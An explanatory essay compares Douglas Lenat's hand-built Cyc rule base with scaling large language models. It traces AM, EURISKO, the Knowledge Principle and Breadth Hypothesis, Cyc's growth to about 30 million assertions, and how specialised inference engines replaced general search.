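# Scaling rule bases and scaling language models as paths to common sense and general intelligence

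## Rule bases, language models and the argument from one to the other

Cyc is an artificial intelligence project that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) began in 1984. Its staff write everyday knowledge by hand, one statement at a time, in a formal language that a program can reason with. Lenat expected that enough of these statements would give the system common sense, and that it would then start to learn by itself and reach general intelligence. His company, Cycorp, took over the project in the mid-1990s and sells software that runs on Cyc.

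A large language model gets its knowledge from text rather than from facts its developers write into it. In a stage called pretraining, developers train a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Since about 2020, the leading AI companies have built larger and larger networks, partly because fitted formulas called scaling laws linked size to better prediction, and partly because they hoped larger networks would gain common sense and general intelligence.

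Rule bases and language models have almost no technology in common, but the plan for scaling them is broadly the same. Developers keep adding to one system by a procedure that already works a little, and expect its ability to become broad. Cyc, a rule base, had a head start of more than thirty years, so people who wonder where the plan leads often look at Cyc.

### One inference in two systems

Socrates is human, and humans are mortal, so Socrates is mortal. A rule base, also called a symbolic knowledge base, is a store of facts and if-then rules in a formal language. In a simplified form of Cyc's notation, the two premises look like this:

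```
(isa Socrates Human)
(implies (isa ?X Human) (mortal ?X))
```

Each line is one assertion, the unit in which Cycorp counts Cyc's size. The symbol ?X is a variable that can stand for anything. Answering questions from these assertions requires an inference engine, a program that derives new conclusions from a rule base. Given the question `(mortal Socrates)`, the engine can work backwards. It searches for a rule whose conclusion has the same form as the question, finds the rule about humans, and substitutes Socrates for ?X. It then has to establish only `(isa Socrates Human)`, which it finds stored as a fact. The answer is yes, and the two assertions together form a proof that a person can read and check. Without the stored fact that Socrates is human, the engine could not answer the question this way, even if the rule base held many other facts about Greek philosophers.

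Inference in a formal logical language follows the same steps whatever the words mean. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example that countries have borders and Andorra is a country, so Andorra has borders. Lenat said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, that such a language allows a mechanical procedure to reach the conclusions a person would reach from the same information.

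A good rule also covers cases that its writer never thought of. One assertion in Cyc is that restricting the flow in a conduit raises the pressure upstream. According to Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021), a marketing document, applications have used it to reason about oil pipelines, blood vessels, traffic and drinking straws. By the same account, Cyc held more than 25 million rules and assertions about some 1.5 million concepts. It also had over 1,100 inference engines, most of them specialised, because a general one ran far too slowly.

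A language model contains no such lines. Suppose the prompt is "Socrates is human. All humans are mortal. Therefore, Socrates is". The program splits this into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then combine the lists in ways set by the model's parameters, no single one of which holds the fact that humans are mortal. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next, and a well-trained model gives "mortal" a high probability. During pretraining, a program repeatedly compared predictions like this with the token that actually followed and adjusted the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

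Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, completes arguments such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are". They counted the model as correct if it gave "mortal" a higher probability than "humans". Working first with letters in place of words (all A are B, all B are C), they found a rough sequence of steps. Early layers favour repeating the opening sentence, so B scores higher than C. Some components then detect that B has appeared twice, another lowers B's score, and others carry C to the end of the sentence, where it scores higher than B. Average performance rose more than fivefold from the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the 345-million-parameter version.

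The same components remained necessary when real words replaced the letters, but parts of the network that encode knowledge of the world also affected the result. Kim and colleagues regard this as contamination. "All pilots are people. All people are blond" implies that all pilots are blond, and an inference engine would derive that conclusion. In the network, the form of the argument is not cleanly separate from the model's stored information about pilots.

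Socrates is also a poor test, because his mortality is a textbook example and a model can complete the sentence from memory. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, used made-up facts instead. The prompt gave three people's birth years and matched each of three other people to someone born in the same year. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model had to give Bob's year without writing out any reasoning. None of the networks, which had up to 8 billion parameters, reliably beat guessing. The largest network with the standard design got about 50% right, against 33% by chance, and lost most of that lead when 500 tokens of unrelated text were included with the facts. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill, and models more than a hundred times larger exist. Letting a model write out the intermediate step also changes the task.

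If a prompt asks whether Socrates is mortal but gives no premises, the model has to supply the missing fact from its parameters. *Layer-Order Inversion*, a 2026 paper on such chains, describes the recall of stored facts as running both through the layers and along the words of the prompt, with each link making the others more probable. This recall often goes wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models answered two simple questions correctly but failed on the question that combined them.

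### Common sense, general intelligence and scale alone

Common sense is the everyday knowledge that writers and speakers assume everyone has, together with the ability to use it. Lenat and Marcus give examples such as "you can't be in two places at once" and the fact that rain wets anything left uncovered outside. They also compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is the same, but any reader understands that the Swedes share the king and not the mother. Cycorp adds that people use this knowledge constantly but rarely say or write it. This is a difficulty for both rule bases and language models, because someone has to notice the knowledge before writing a rule for it, and a collection of text may only imply it.

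General intelligence is competence across most of the tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones. Lenat and Marcus set a stricter standard, listing sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, among them deduction, analogy, a working model of what other people know, and the ability to trace every answer to its sources. They concede that people don't usually require that last ability of one another. A system could therefore be generally competent and still lack some of the capabilities on their list.

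For both kinds of system, the opposite of general competence is brittleness, which means failing on cases slightly outside those the system was built or trained for. Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles because the user had reported reddish spots. His paper with Marcus gives a language-model example from 2023. Just after writing that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, ChatGPT answered that there was no way to know whether he dies during it.

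Scale alone means more parameters, data and computation, with the same training method. The nearest equivalent for a rule base is more assertions, with the same formal language and inference methods. The histories of Cyc and language models are not clean tests of scale alone, because the methods changed too. Cyc's engineers added hundreds of specialised inference engines and stopped requiring the whole rule base to be consistent, requiring consistency only within each context. Developers of language models added reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to pretraining. A forecast about scale alone is therefore narrower than a forecast about language models.

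### Cyc as a warning and as a precedent

People who compare the two usually do so in a sentence or two. Spelled out, the pessimistic version runs:

1. Adding assertions to Cyc brought gains at first.
2. Its builders expected that beyond some size the system would hold enough to learn by reading and experiment, and that its ability would then become general.
3. Cyc grew for four decades and this did not happen.
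4. Language models are like Cyc in the relevant respects. More parameters, text and computation have brought gains, and many of their builders expect generality further along.
5. So more of the same will not make language models generally intelligent either.

Lenat called the threshold the priming of a "knowledge pump". In *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu (2025) estimates that Cyc grew to roughly 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and concludes that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

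One could also draw a weaker conclusion, either that the gains from growth will shrink or that a builder's forecast of a threshold deserves less trust than it gets. The claim about forecasts depends on how people judge a project into which they have put a large part of their lives or money, and hardly at all on the technology.

Cyc's history also serves the opposite case:

1. Broad competence needs a vast stock of everyday knowledge, as Lenat held.
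2. Cyc fell short because people had to write that stock by hand, in logic.
3. Pretraining supplies the stock without the handwork.
4. So language models, if they go on growing, should reach the general ability that Cyc's builders expected.

On this reading, Lenat was right about what intelligence needs and wrong only about how to supply it. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram, who had known Lenat since the early 1980s, made a related point in an obituary, *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). He argued that useful reasoning about the world requires other frameworks besides logic. That view is compatible with everything Lenat believed about breadth.

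Lenat himself did not take the optimistic view of language models. He and Marcus traced the models' mistakes to understanding too little about how the world works, which an optimist could take as a reason to train on more text. But they also found the models weak at reasoning, and proposed joining them to a system like Cyc. Cycorp had earlier drawn its own parallel between neural networks and expert systems (programs that apply the rules of human specialists). It said both looked promising at first, then stalled for decades until computers became more than 100,000 times cheaper and faster. Networks also lacked training data and inexpensive parallel processors. Cycorp counted 150 other things that expert systems lacked, and said it had since engineered them all. The company had a product to sell, but neural networks did stall, and for a long time an argument from past disappointment would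 have counted against them too.

### What an argument from analogy needs

Both versions of the argument start from Cyc's failure but differ on its cause. Pessimists think that accumulating knowledge would never have produced general ability, while optimists blame the way Cyc acquired its knowledge. Philosophers of analogy treat this kind of disagreement as central.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy. A source resembles a target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one. Here the source is Cyc, the target is language models, and the further feature is the failure to become general. Such an argument never guarantees its conclusion, but it may make the conclusion more probable, or it may only show that the idea is worth investigating.

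Counting resemblances is a bad way to judge an analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they have inhabitants. The resemblances are real, but they give his conclusion very little support because none of them shows what produces life. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed conditions that deal with such cases. The resemblances must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the two sides must not be known to differ in anything essential to that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her causal requirement as slightly too strict, because a firm statistical link is sometimes enough, but the resemblances must still be relevant to the inferred feature in some way.

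Cyc's failure therefore supports no conclusion about language models unless we know its cause. If Cyc stalled because a staff of a hundred or so could not write rules fast enough, we can learn little from its history about a system that takes in a trillion words of existing text. But the lesson may apply fully to language models if Cyc stalled because no amount of stored knowledge amounts to an ability to handle new cases. An analogy is also weaker when we know little about either side, and outsiders know less about Cyc than they would like. Liu complains that Cycorp is secretive and insular.

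Some analogies are most useful when they suggest a test. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Several companies are already testing, at great expense, whether scaling language models leads to general intelligence.

Cyc's trouble could have had several causes, and each suggests a way to compare rule bases with language models. Rules may have been the wrong kind of thing to accumulate. The people who wrote them may have been too slow, or may have left out knowledge that people never state. The method of applying stored knowledge to new cases may have broken down as the store grew. Or Cyc may have been unable to learn by itself, so that it stopped growing whenever people stopped adding to it.

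| Respect | Cyc | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Unit added | Assertions | Parameters, training text and computation |
| Source | Staff who write down what everyone knows | Mostly text that people wrote for other purposes |
| Way of applying it | Inference engines that chain assertions | Calculation through the network, with or without written-out steps |
| Self-sustained learning | Expected once the rule base was large enough | Parameters normally stay fixed after training |
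| Measured return | Very few public test results | Prediction error and scores on many public tests |

Both versions of the argument assume that growth improved ability early on and that the gains can be compared between the two kinds of system. The measured return on growth therefore belongs in the comparison, although it could not have caused Cyc's failure. An assertion is a statement that someone can read and count, whereas a parameter is a number with no meaning by itself, and a token of training text may add nothing that the network lacked. Because thirty million assertions and a trillion parameters or tokens cannot be plotted on the same axis, any comparison of returns has to rest on what each system could do at each size.

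## Why a large enough rule base was expected to teach itself

Lenat came to Cyc from machine learning. In the decade before, he had written two programs, AM and EURISKO, that made discoveries largely by themselves for a while and then stopped. He concluded that they needed more knowledge to continue, and he began Cyc to supply it.

### Two programs that ran out of discoveries

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project of 1976. He gave it 115 simple concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what is worth trying. The program stored each concept as a record with slots for things such as its definition, examples and generalisations. It also kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and scored each task by adding up the worth of the reasons for doing it. AM repeatedly took the task with the highest score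 and ran the heuristics that applied, which could fill a slot, create a concept or add tasks to the list.

One heuristic was to loosen tests that almost nothing passes. Two sets picked at random are hardly ever equal, so loosening "is equal to" can give "has the same length as", which is close to the idea of number. AM eventually reached the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It had no names for them. Lenat watched the runs and renamed the concepts he recognised.

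It is hard to judge how much of this the heuristics did. In 1984 the researchers Ritchie and Hanna objected that Lenat's descriptions of AM were too vague and inconsistent to show how it worked. In a reply written with John Seely Brown, Lenat admitted a few inconsistencies and agreed that he should have provided the code.

AM also stopped making new discoveries. After its early finds it went back to rudimentary arithmetic, and eventually it printed a warning that no task on its list scored above 200. Lenat explained this with a rough count. Each interesting discovery had drawn on about 24 heuristics, and each heuristic had contributed to about 24 discoveries, so there were about as many discoveries as heuristics. A program with a few hundred heuristics and no way of inventing more should therefore make a few hundred discoveries. When Lenat added heuristics by hand, AM discovered more and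 then stopped again.

The obvious remedy was a program that could also invent heuristics. AM could not, partly because Lenat had written it in Lisp. Small changes to the short Lisp programs that defined its mathematical concepts often produced other sensible concepts, but similar changes to Lisp programs that encoded heuristics nearly always produced nonsense. For EURISKO, Lenat designed a new language that made useful variations on a heuristic easier to find.

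In 1981 Lenat entered EURISKO in a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game whose players build fleets on a fixed budget. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, of which 75 were slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. It won, and won again the next year after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%. Each morning he had reviewed the night's results, removed heuristics he thought bad and added others, because the program could otherwise stay stuck on a bad one for a long time.

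EURISKO also stopped making progress. It used heuristics to invent new ones, but each heuristic it used for this worked only a dozen or so times. Lenat estimated that 100 hand-written heuristics might lead to 1,000 discoveries, and that 100 rules for making heuristics might lead to 1,000 heuristics and, through them, 10,000 discoveries. An extra layer raises the total, but the total still depends on what a person put in at the start.

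### Learning at the edge of knowledge

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987), a conference paper expanded for a journal in 1991, is the main statement of the theory that Lenat built on this experience. Edward Feigenbaum, of Stanford University, had helped to build the first expert systems. The two wrote that they had expected computing time to limit EURISKO, and had hoped the limit would be the need to learn new representations, but that the program turned out to need a large share of the knowledge that everyone has. They compared AM and EURISKO to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees to start a blaze. They thought the programs' methods were probably adequate.

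Lenat (1989) gave the reason in *When Will Machines Learn?*: "most of our learning occurs at the fringe of what we already know." People usually learn something new by finding something similar that they know and remembering the differences. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) worked through an example in *CYC*, the project's original plan. Suppose a system contains an analogy between medicine and warfare, with bacteria as enemy soldiers and drugs as weapons. If it also has a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine the enemy from within, but no matching medical rule, it could propose one and do most of the rewording itself. A program containing only set theory has no such analogies to use. A larger rule base has more to compare new things with, so learning ought to speed up as it grows.

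AM and EURISKO show that a small stock of knowledge runs out, but not whether a large one would eventually run out too. Lenat's evidence that it would not was that people seem to go on learning all their lives. But Lenat and Feigenbaum granted that evolution has given babies brains well suited to learning, and senses that filter the world for them. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between people and these programs comes from what people know and how much from the brains and senses they are born with.

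### The Knowledge Principle and the Breadth Hypothesis

Lenat and Feigenbaum stated their theory as a series of named claims. Under the Knowledge Principle, a system performs a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of that task: facts, concepts, methods, models and rules of thumb. They contrasted this with an older view in AI that good performance came from the inference engine.

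Their best evidence was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and colleagues had built to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C20H43N, Lenat and Feigenbaum listed how many candidate structures remained as the program used more kinds of chemical knowledge:

| Knowledge added | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
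| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

When only one candidate is left, no search is needed. A faster computer could have checked the 43 million candidates sooner, but chemists already knew how to avoid checking them. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a program can perform many useful tasks competently with only 50 to 1,000 if-then rules, and that adding about as many again brings it much of the way to expert level.

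Dendral's knowledge was all chemistry, however, and Cyc was meant to contain what everyone knows. The argument for including so much was the Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that to behave intelligently in unexpected situations, a system must often fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, look for breaks as one looks for leaks in a pipe, switch the circuit off and on, or hit it. In another example, someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would see that the machine can still be used for large parts but not for small ones, which might fall through. An expert system that schedules work for the machine doesn't contain the fact that the plate is a solid object, because its builders never needed to include it.

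Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less hard evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis, and said they would otherwise have called it the Breadth Principle. They mostly listed things that narrow programs could not do. Such failures make it plausible that general knowledge is necessary, but they can't show that it would be enough.

Lenat and Feigenbaum addressed that gap with a bolder claim, the "Knowledge is All There Is" Hypothesis, which holds that intelligent behaviour does not require a sophisticated control structure that is yet to be discovered. A control structure decides which piece of knowledge a program uses next. They argued that researchers already understood deduction, induction, analogy and generalisation well enough, and that a strategy for choosing among them is just more knowledge. The program could try one strategy, track its progress, and use other knowledge to decide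 when to switch.

The expert systems of the time did work with very simple control. Mycin, a medical program, reasoned backwards exhaustively from its conclusions, much as in the Socrates example. But exhaustive search is easy when there are only a few hundred rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences from pairs of entries. They meant this to show how much a million entries could yield, but it also shows how much a program might have to search. They openly put off the problem of how Cyc would find the few relevant entries. They would wait until the program was finding distant analogies by long searches, see what extra knowledge people use to shorten such searches, and add that too.

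### Hand entry, reading and experiment

If learning needs knowledge, the first large body of knowledge has to come from something other than learning. Lenat saw two ways to get it. One was to work out everything that nature builds into a newborn child, put it in a machine with a suitable body, and let the machine grow up. The other was to write down what everybody knows, which he called priming the pump.

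Letting the program read from the start would have taken less work, but he thought reading already requires the common-sense knowledge the program lacked. The 1985 plan quotes two sentences suggested by the computer scientist John McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader knows at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death, though neither sentence states either fact. To infer this, a program must know that people react only to events they are aware of, that the dead are aware of nothing, and that news of famous people spreads, especially to their old enemies.

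Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore proposed three stages:

1. People slowly enter a large, broad knowledge base by hand.
2. Once the system knows enough, it acquires more by reading and by absorbing databases, which is now faster than hand entry.
3. When it reaches the frontier of what humanity knows, it has nobody left to learn from, and goes on by doing its own research.

They drew this as a graph of learning rates. Let K be the amount the system knows, h the rate at which people add to it by hand, and r(K) the rate at which it can learn by reading. Hand entry makes sense until the crossover, where r(K) overtakes h. For the plan to work, r has to rise with K and pass h while the rule base is still small enough for people to build by hand.

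No program had yet given any evidence of either. By Lenat and Feigenbaum's own account, every program ever written, including AM and EURISKO, lay so far to the left of the graph that its learning curve was more or less flat, so the rising part was a conjecture. It is also hard to reconcile with their claim that, for any single task, more knowledge improves performance steeply up to competence and then less and less, because only rare cases remain. If learning is a task like any other, as they also held, the learning curve could flatten too, and they gave no reason to expect this to happen only after the crossover.

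### Where the numbers came from

The 1985 plan used a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles as its measure of breadth. Cyc's staff were to enter the facts in the articles and, more importantly, whatever the writers had taken for granted. The first article they tried has three sentences on coke, a fuel made by heating coal without air and used to extract metal from ore. The article doesn't state, for example, that a fuel normally gets used up, or that the products of an industrial process are worth more than its inputs. The staff then attached each fact to the most general concept for which it held, so that it could be used for other articles as well.

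Lenat's group counted two articles as the same type if a person could fairly easily make the second by copying and editing the first. Articles on lions and tigers are the same type, but those on cheese and cheesemaking are not. An earlier survey of articles had suggested about 400 types. The group planned to encode one article of each type, about 1,000 paragraphs in all, and expected to meet most of the necessary common sense along the way. Between 1988 and 1993, 10 to 50 lightly trained people would then copy and edit their way through the other 99% of articles. At one paragraph per person per day, and with most articles only a paragraph long, that makes 30,000 days of work, which matches the plan's figure of 150 person-years if a year has about 200 working days.

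The calculation depends on articles eventually needing few new common-sense entries. In the autumn of 1985, an average article still required dozens. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd guessed that after the first few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles. Lenat reported in 1989 that each new fact was taking less and less work to enter. That was encouraging for h, the speed of hand entry, but it did not show whether Cyc could learn by reading.

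By 1987 the target was about a million concepts, each stored as a "frame", a record with slots like those in AM. Lenat and Feigenbaum cited three estimates that came out near this figure:

- For Cyc, 30,000 articles at 30 frames each make 900,000.
- A Japanese project to build an electronic dictionary expected 200,000 words, with one frame per word for each of a few languages.
- The AI researcher Marvin Minsky supposed that people form four lasting memories an hour until adulthood. Over the roughly 200,000 hours between birth and the age of 21, that makes 800,000.

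The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since each estimate multiplies something countable by a guess. Counting the brain's connections gives a far larger number, which Lenat and Feigenbaum set aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories. They then argued that 20% to 50% of the million would be enough. For a listener to recognise the familiar concept in a speaker's comparison about 30% of the time, the listener has to know about 30% of all such concepts. This assumes that good comparisons are spread evenly over everything people know, an assumption they said they made for lack of data. They estimated that the work would take about a decade, $50 million and two person-centuries of labour. Cyc eventually took roughly ten times as much labour.

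In 1989 Lenat counted half a million entries in Cyc. He expected that number to grow tenfold by mid-1990 and tenfold again, to 50 million, by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he thought, it would become cheaper to let the system learn mostly on its own and from online texts. He jokingly gave the date as September 1, 1994, which was ten years after the project began and matched its ten-year plan.

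Lenat (1995), in *CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure*, described the project as "moving toward the transition point". Cyc then held about a million hand-written axioms, and he now gave a million as the original goal. The required quantity had gone from under a million to tens of millions and back to a million, although the figures are not directly comparable because they are in different units (frames, entries and axioms). The expected date of the crossover stayed in the mid-1990s. It seems to have been based on the length of the plan, not on any measurement of how much a program must know before it can read.

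In their 1985 plan, Lenat and his colleagues listed ways the project could fail, and recommended rethinking all of it if Cyc could not represent an example of every article type within a few years. Failure of the central prediction was harder to recognise. If connecting Cyc to other AI programs did not improve them, the plan allowed that Cyc might not have passed "the knee of the curve", and they would have to wait until it was nearly full size. This is a reasonable position for anyone who believes in a threshold, but it means that disappointing results below the threshold never count against the theory. Lenat and Feigenbaum called the evidence for the Knowledge Principle overwhelming and for the Breadth Hypothesis strong. They saw only a moderate basis for the three stages, and merely suggestive evidence that anyone could complete them by 2000.

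### Objections and replies

McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, read a draft of *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* in 1987 and replied with a friendly letter full of doubts. He wondered whether one could add new kinds of knowledge to a system without changing its basic formalism. Mycin, for example, had no way to represent events happening in time, and he asked whether someone could add this with new rules or would have to rewrite the program. He also asked whether everything would need rewriting every five years.

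McCarthy also asked how a system would combine things it had learned separately. Suppose it knows about horses and children's birthday parties but nothing that connects them, and someone suggests bringing a horse to a party to give rides. The system has to consider whether the horse suits the children's ages, what the others will do while one child rides, and how to handle any who are frightened. He thought this required logic or something equivalent.

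Lenat and Feigenbaum's general reply to such worries was to build the system and see what happened. If something proved awkward to represent, Cyc's engineers would extend the language. McCarthy turned out to be right that extending it would not be enough. In 1995 Lenat reported that frames and slots had proved clumsy for statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", or for what one country believes another wanted, and that the project had moved to a form of logic. Lenat presented the change as sensible and practical, and perhaps it was, but it weakens the claim that researchers in the mid-1980s already understood representation and inference well enough and lacked only the content.

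The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a more fundamental criticism in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a critique of the longer version of the paper. He accused Lenat and Feigenbaum of jumping straight to engineering from a broad intuition that intelligence takes a great deal of knowledge. In his view, they had skipped the conceptual work in between, such as explaining what it is for a symbol to be about something and how its meaning depends on the circumstances in which an agent uses it. Smith thought intelligence belonged to agents that take part in the world, and he doubted that a store of explicit statements could capture it.

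Cyc's builders partly conceded Smith's point about circumstances. At first they had stripped assertions of context as far as possible and put them all in one pool. Later they marked each assertion with the contexts in which it holds. For example, people can usually see one another's noses but not their hearts, but this doesn't hold during heart surgery. A context in Cyc is itself an object described by more assertions, though, so this change didn't answer Smith's other question, about how symbols connect to the world. Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned to describe perception and movement in enough detail for Cyc to understand people who see and move. They regarded Cyc's limits as engineering problems, even those that others said could not be overcome in principle.

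The argument came up again in 2008, in an online debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI might suddenly improve itself. Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving program anyone had built, and that Lenat had then wasted his time on Cyc. He thought EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson replied that anyone so impressed by EURISKO should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it, that researchers overrate architecture and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

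Yudkowsky answered by comparing Cyc to chimpanzees, which share most of our DNA and much of the large-scale structure of our brains. A trainer can get a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France", but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He argued that if a brain so similar to ours cannot use that fact, storing it in a far cruder system achieves very little. Hanson pointed out that computers already did many things that no one can train a chimpanzee to do, and thought it was an open question which weak ability would lead to stronger ones. He did not expect Cyc to produce human-level AI soon, because it still held such a small fraction of what people know.

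Hanson also predicted that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects should want to use Cyc's knowledge, and a system able to use Cyc should arrive well before one able to use ordinary human writing, because Cyc is much more structured. One commenter asked whether an AI might skip such databases and learn directly from Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web. Developers later did something close to this when they trained language models on ordinary writing without first giving them a rule base. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, lists "Cyc is not a Promising Approach to Machine Intelligence" among the predictions that are relatively easy to judge, and records that Yudkowsky agreed with the statement and Hanson disagreed. Hanson's broader claim, that content matters more than architecture, is harder to judge because the developers of language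 models changed both.

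## What happened as Cyc and other rule bases grew

Lenat had expected Cyc to start learning by itself in the mid-1990s, but it did not, and his staff went on adding to it by hand. The fullest record of its growth comes from Liu, who searched four decades of papers, talks and press reports for figures. Liu is hostile to the project, but most of the figures come from Lenat himself.

### Thirty million assertions

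By Liu's count, there were about 1 million assertions in 1990. Reaching 30 million in 2022 took just under five doublings, or one every six and a half years.

Cyc's rule base grew unevenly. It still had about 1 million entries in 1995, because Lenat's group had changed the formal language and, by Liu's account, had to enter everything again. In *Scaling Up*, Lenat (2005) gave a figure of over 3 million. The total reached about 15 million by 2015 and doubled in the next seven years.

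Lenat's papers also record how much labour the project had used, so we can estimate how much labour each new assertion took. The last column assumes a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Year | Assertions | Person-years so far | Work per assertion added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | About 1 million | About 100 | 12 minutes |
| 2005 | Over 3 million | Almost 1,000 | About 50 minutes |
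| 2022 | About 30 million | About 2,000 | 4 minutes |

At Liu's estimate of $100,000 per person-year, these come to roughly $10, $45 and $4 per assertion. Liu's own figures are $5 for 1990 to 2010 and $0.70 after 2015, which are hard to reconcile with Liu's totals, since $200 million divided by 30 million assertions is almost $7. Liu's total of $60 million by 2002 also conflicts with Cycorp's statement on its website that $100 million went into research in the first decade. Assertions probably did get much cheaper after 2005, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

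Cycorp's staff also spent time writing inference engines and working for customers, which may explain why the middle period was expensive. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

The later fall in effort per assertion could mean that Cyc's existing knowledge was making new knowledge easier to add, as the theory predicted. But Liu points out that many of the later assertions were for particular customers, and it is easier to formalise a company's written rules than to work out what everyone knows about fruit. Lenat once estimated that a rule took about 80 minutes to write, including interviews and testing. At that rate, 30 million assertions would have taken 20,000 person-years, ten times the actual figure, so most of them must have been much quicker to write.

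Cycorp could not have sped this up just by hiring more people. According to Lenat and Marcus, when it tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the reporting chains grew longer.

The number of assertions is also a poor measure of what Cyc contained. Lenat called the exact figure a red herring in 1995. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and one rule, that people in one occupation usually don't practise another, replaced a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A similar rule about species replaced about 100 million statements that one kind of living thing is not another. In Cognitive World in 2017, Lenat compared Cyc's 15 million entries with the 70 billion facts that Google claimed for its search engine. He argued that Cyc could answer far more questions because it could reason a few steps from its entries. He was right that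 one good general rule can replace a great many facts, so a thirtyfold increase in assertions is little evidence of how much more Cyc could do.

### What growth did to reasoning

Wolfram recalled that Lenat at first thought the main problem was how to search for correct inferences. An example from Lenat and Marcus shows why this search gets harder as a rule base grows. The task is to work out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Six rules are enough, including that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something. The inference engine starts by assuming that the parent is not smiling, then combines statements two at a time. It combines "a daughter is a child" with "people love their children" to infer that people love their daughters, and then infers that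 this person loves this daughter. After about half a dozen more steps, it reaches a contradiction, so the assumption was wrong and the parent is smiling.

An inference engine with six rules has few combinations to try, but with tens of millions of rules, nearly every pair it could combine is irrelevant to the question.

Many developers of rule bases avoid this problem by using a simpler language. A knowledge graph, for example, stores only links between pairs of things, such as Austin and Texas. Lenat wanted to represent anything people say to each other, including the claim that Putin wants the U.S. to be worried about what China will do. This required a higher-order logic, which allows general statements about properties and relations as well as things. The logic also needed additions to represent beliefs and wishes.

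Inference is harder in such a language. An inference engine is complete if it can derive every conclusion that follows from its premises, and Liu notes that a theorem related to Gödel's shows that no engine can be complete for full higher-order logic. Even an incomplete general engine was far too slow. Lenat wrote in 1995 that his group "gave up completeness of inference in return for expressiveness and efficiency".

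The efficiency came from special-purpose engines. Cyc kept each assertion in the expressive language but could also store it in forms that suited faster methods. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, for example, a general engine would have to follow dozens of links, from city to state to country and so on. One of Cyc's special engines worked out all such chains in advance and could look up the answer in one step. Others solved quadratic equations or balanced chemical ones. Cyc had 20 of these engines in 1989, and the number later grew to over 1,100. On each problem, the fastest engine that could make progress did its part, and then all the engines could try what remained. If the time limit ran out, Cyc stopped without an answer.

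Cyc's general engine remained as a last resort until someone noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. Cycorp then switched it off. Liu dates this to 2010, while Lenat said in 2023 that it happened "about one decade ago." Lenat reported that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Adding new engines was good engineering, but it departed from the original theory. Lenat and Feigenbaum had hoped that more knowledge would shorten long searches. But when Cyc was too slow for a new application, its staff showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often programmed a new engine based on the answer. Cyc's later performance therefore depended a good deal on new methods as well as a larger rule base, and an unfamiliar kind of problem could still require a programmer.

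Liu also quotes stronger claims that former employees made on an online forum. One wrote that much of Cyc's output on customer projects came from hand-made algorithms rather than from common-sense reasoning, and that Lenat did not always realise this. Liu calls these comments unverified rumours, but they fit what Lenat himself said about where new engines came from.

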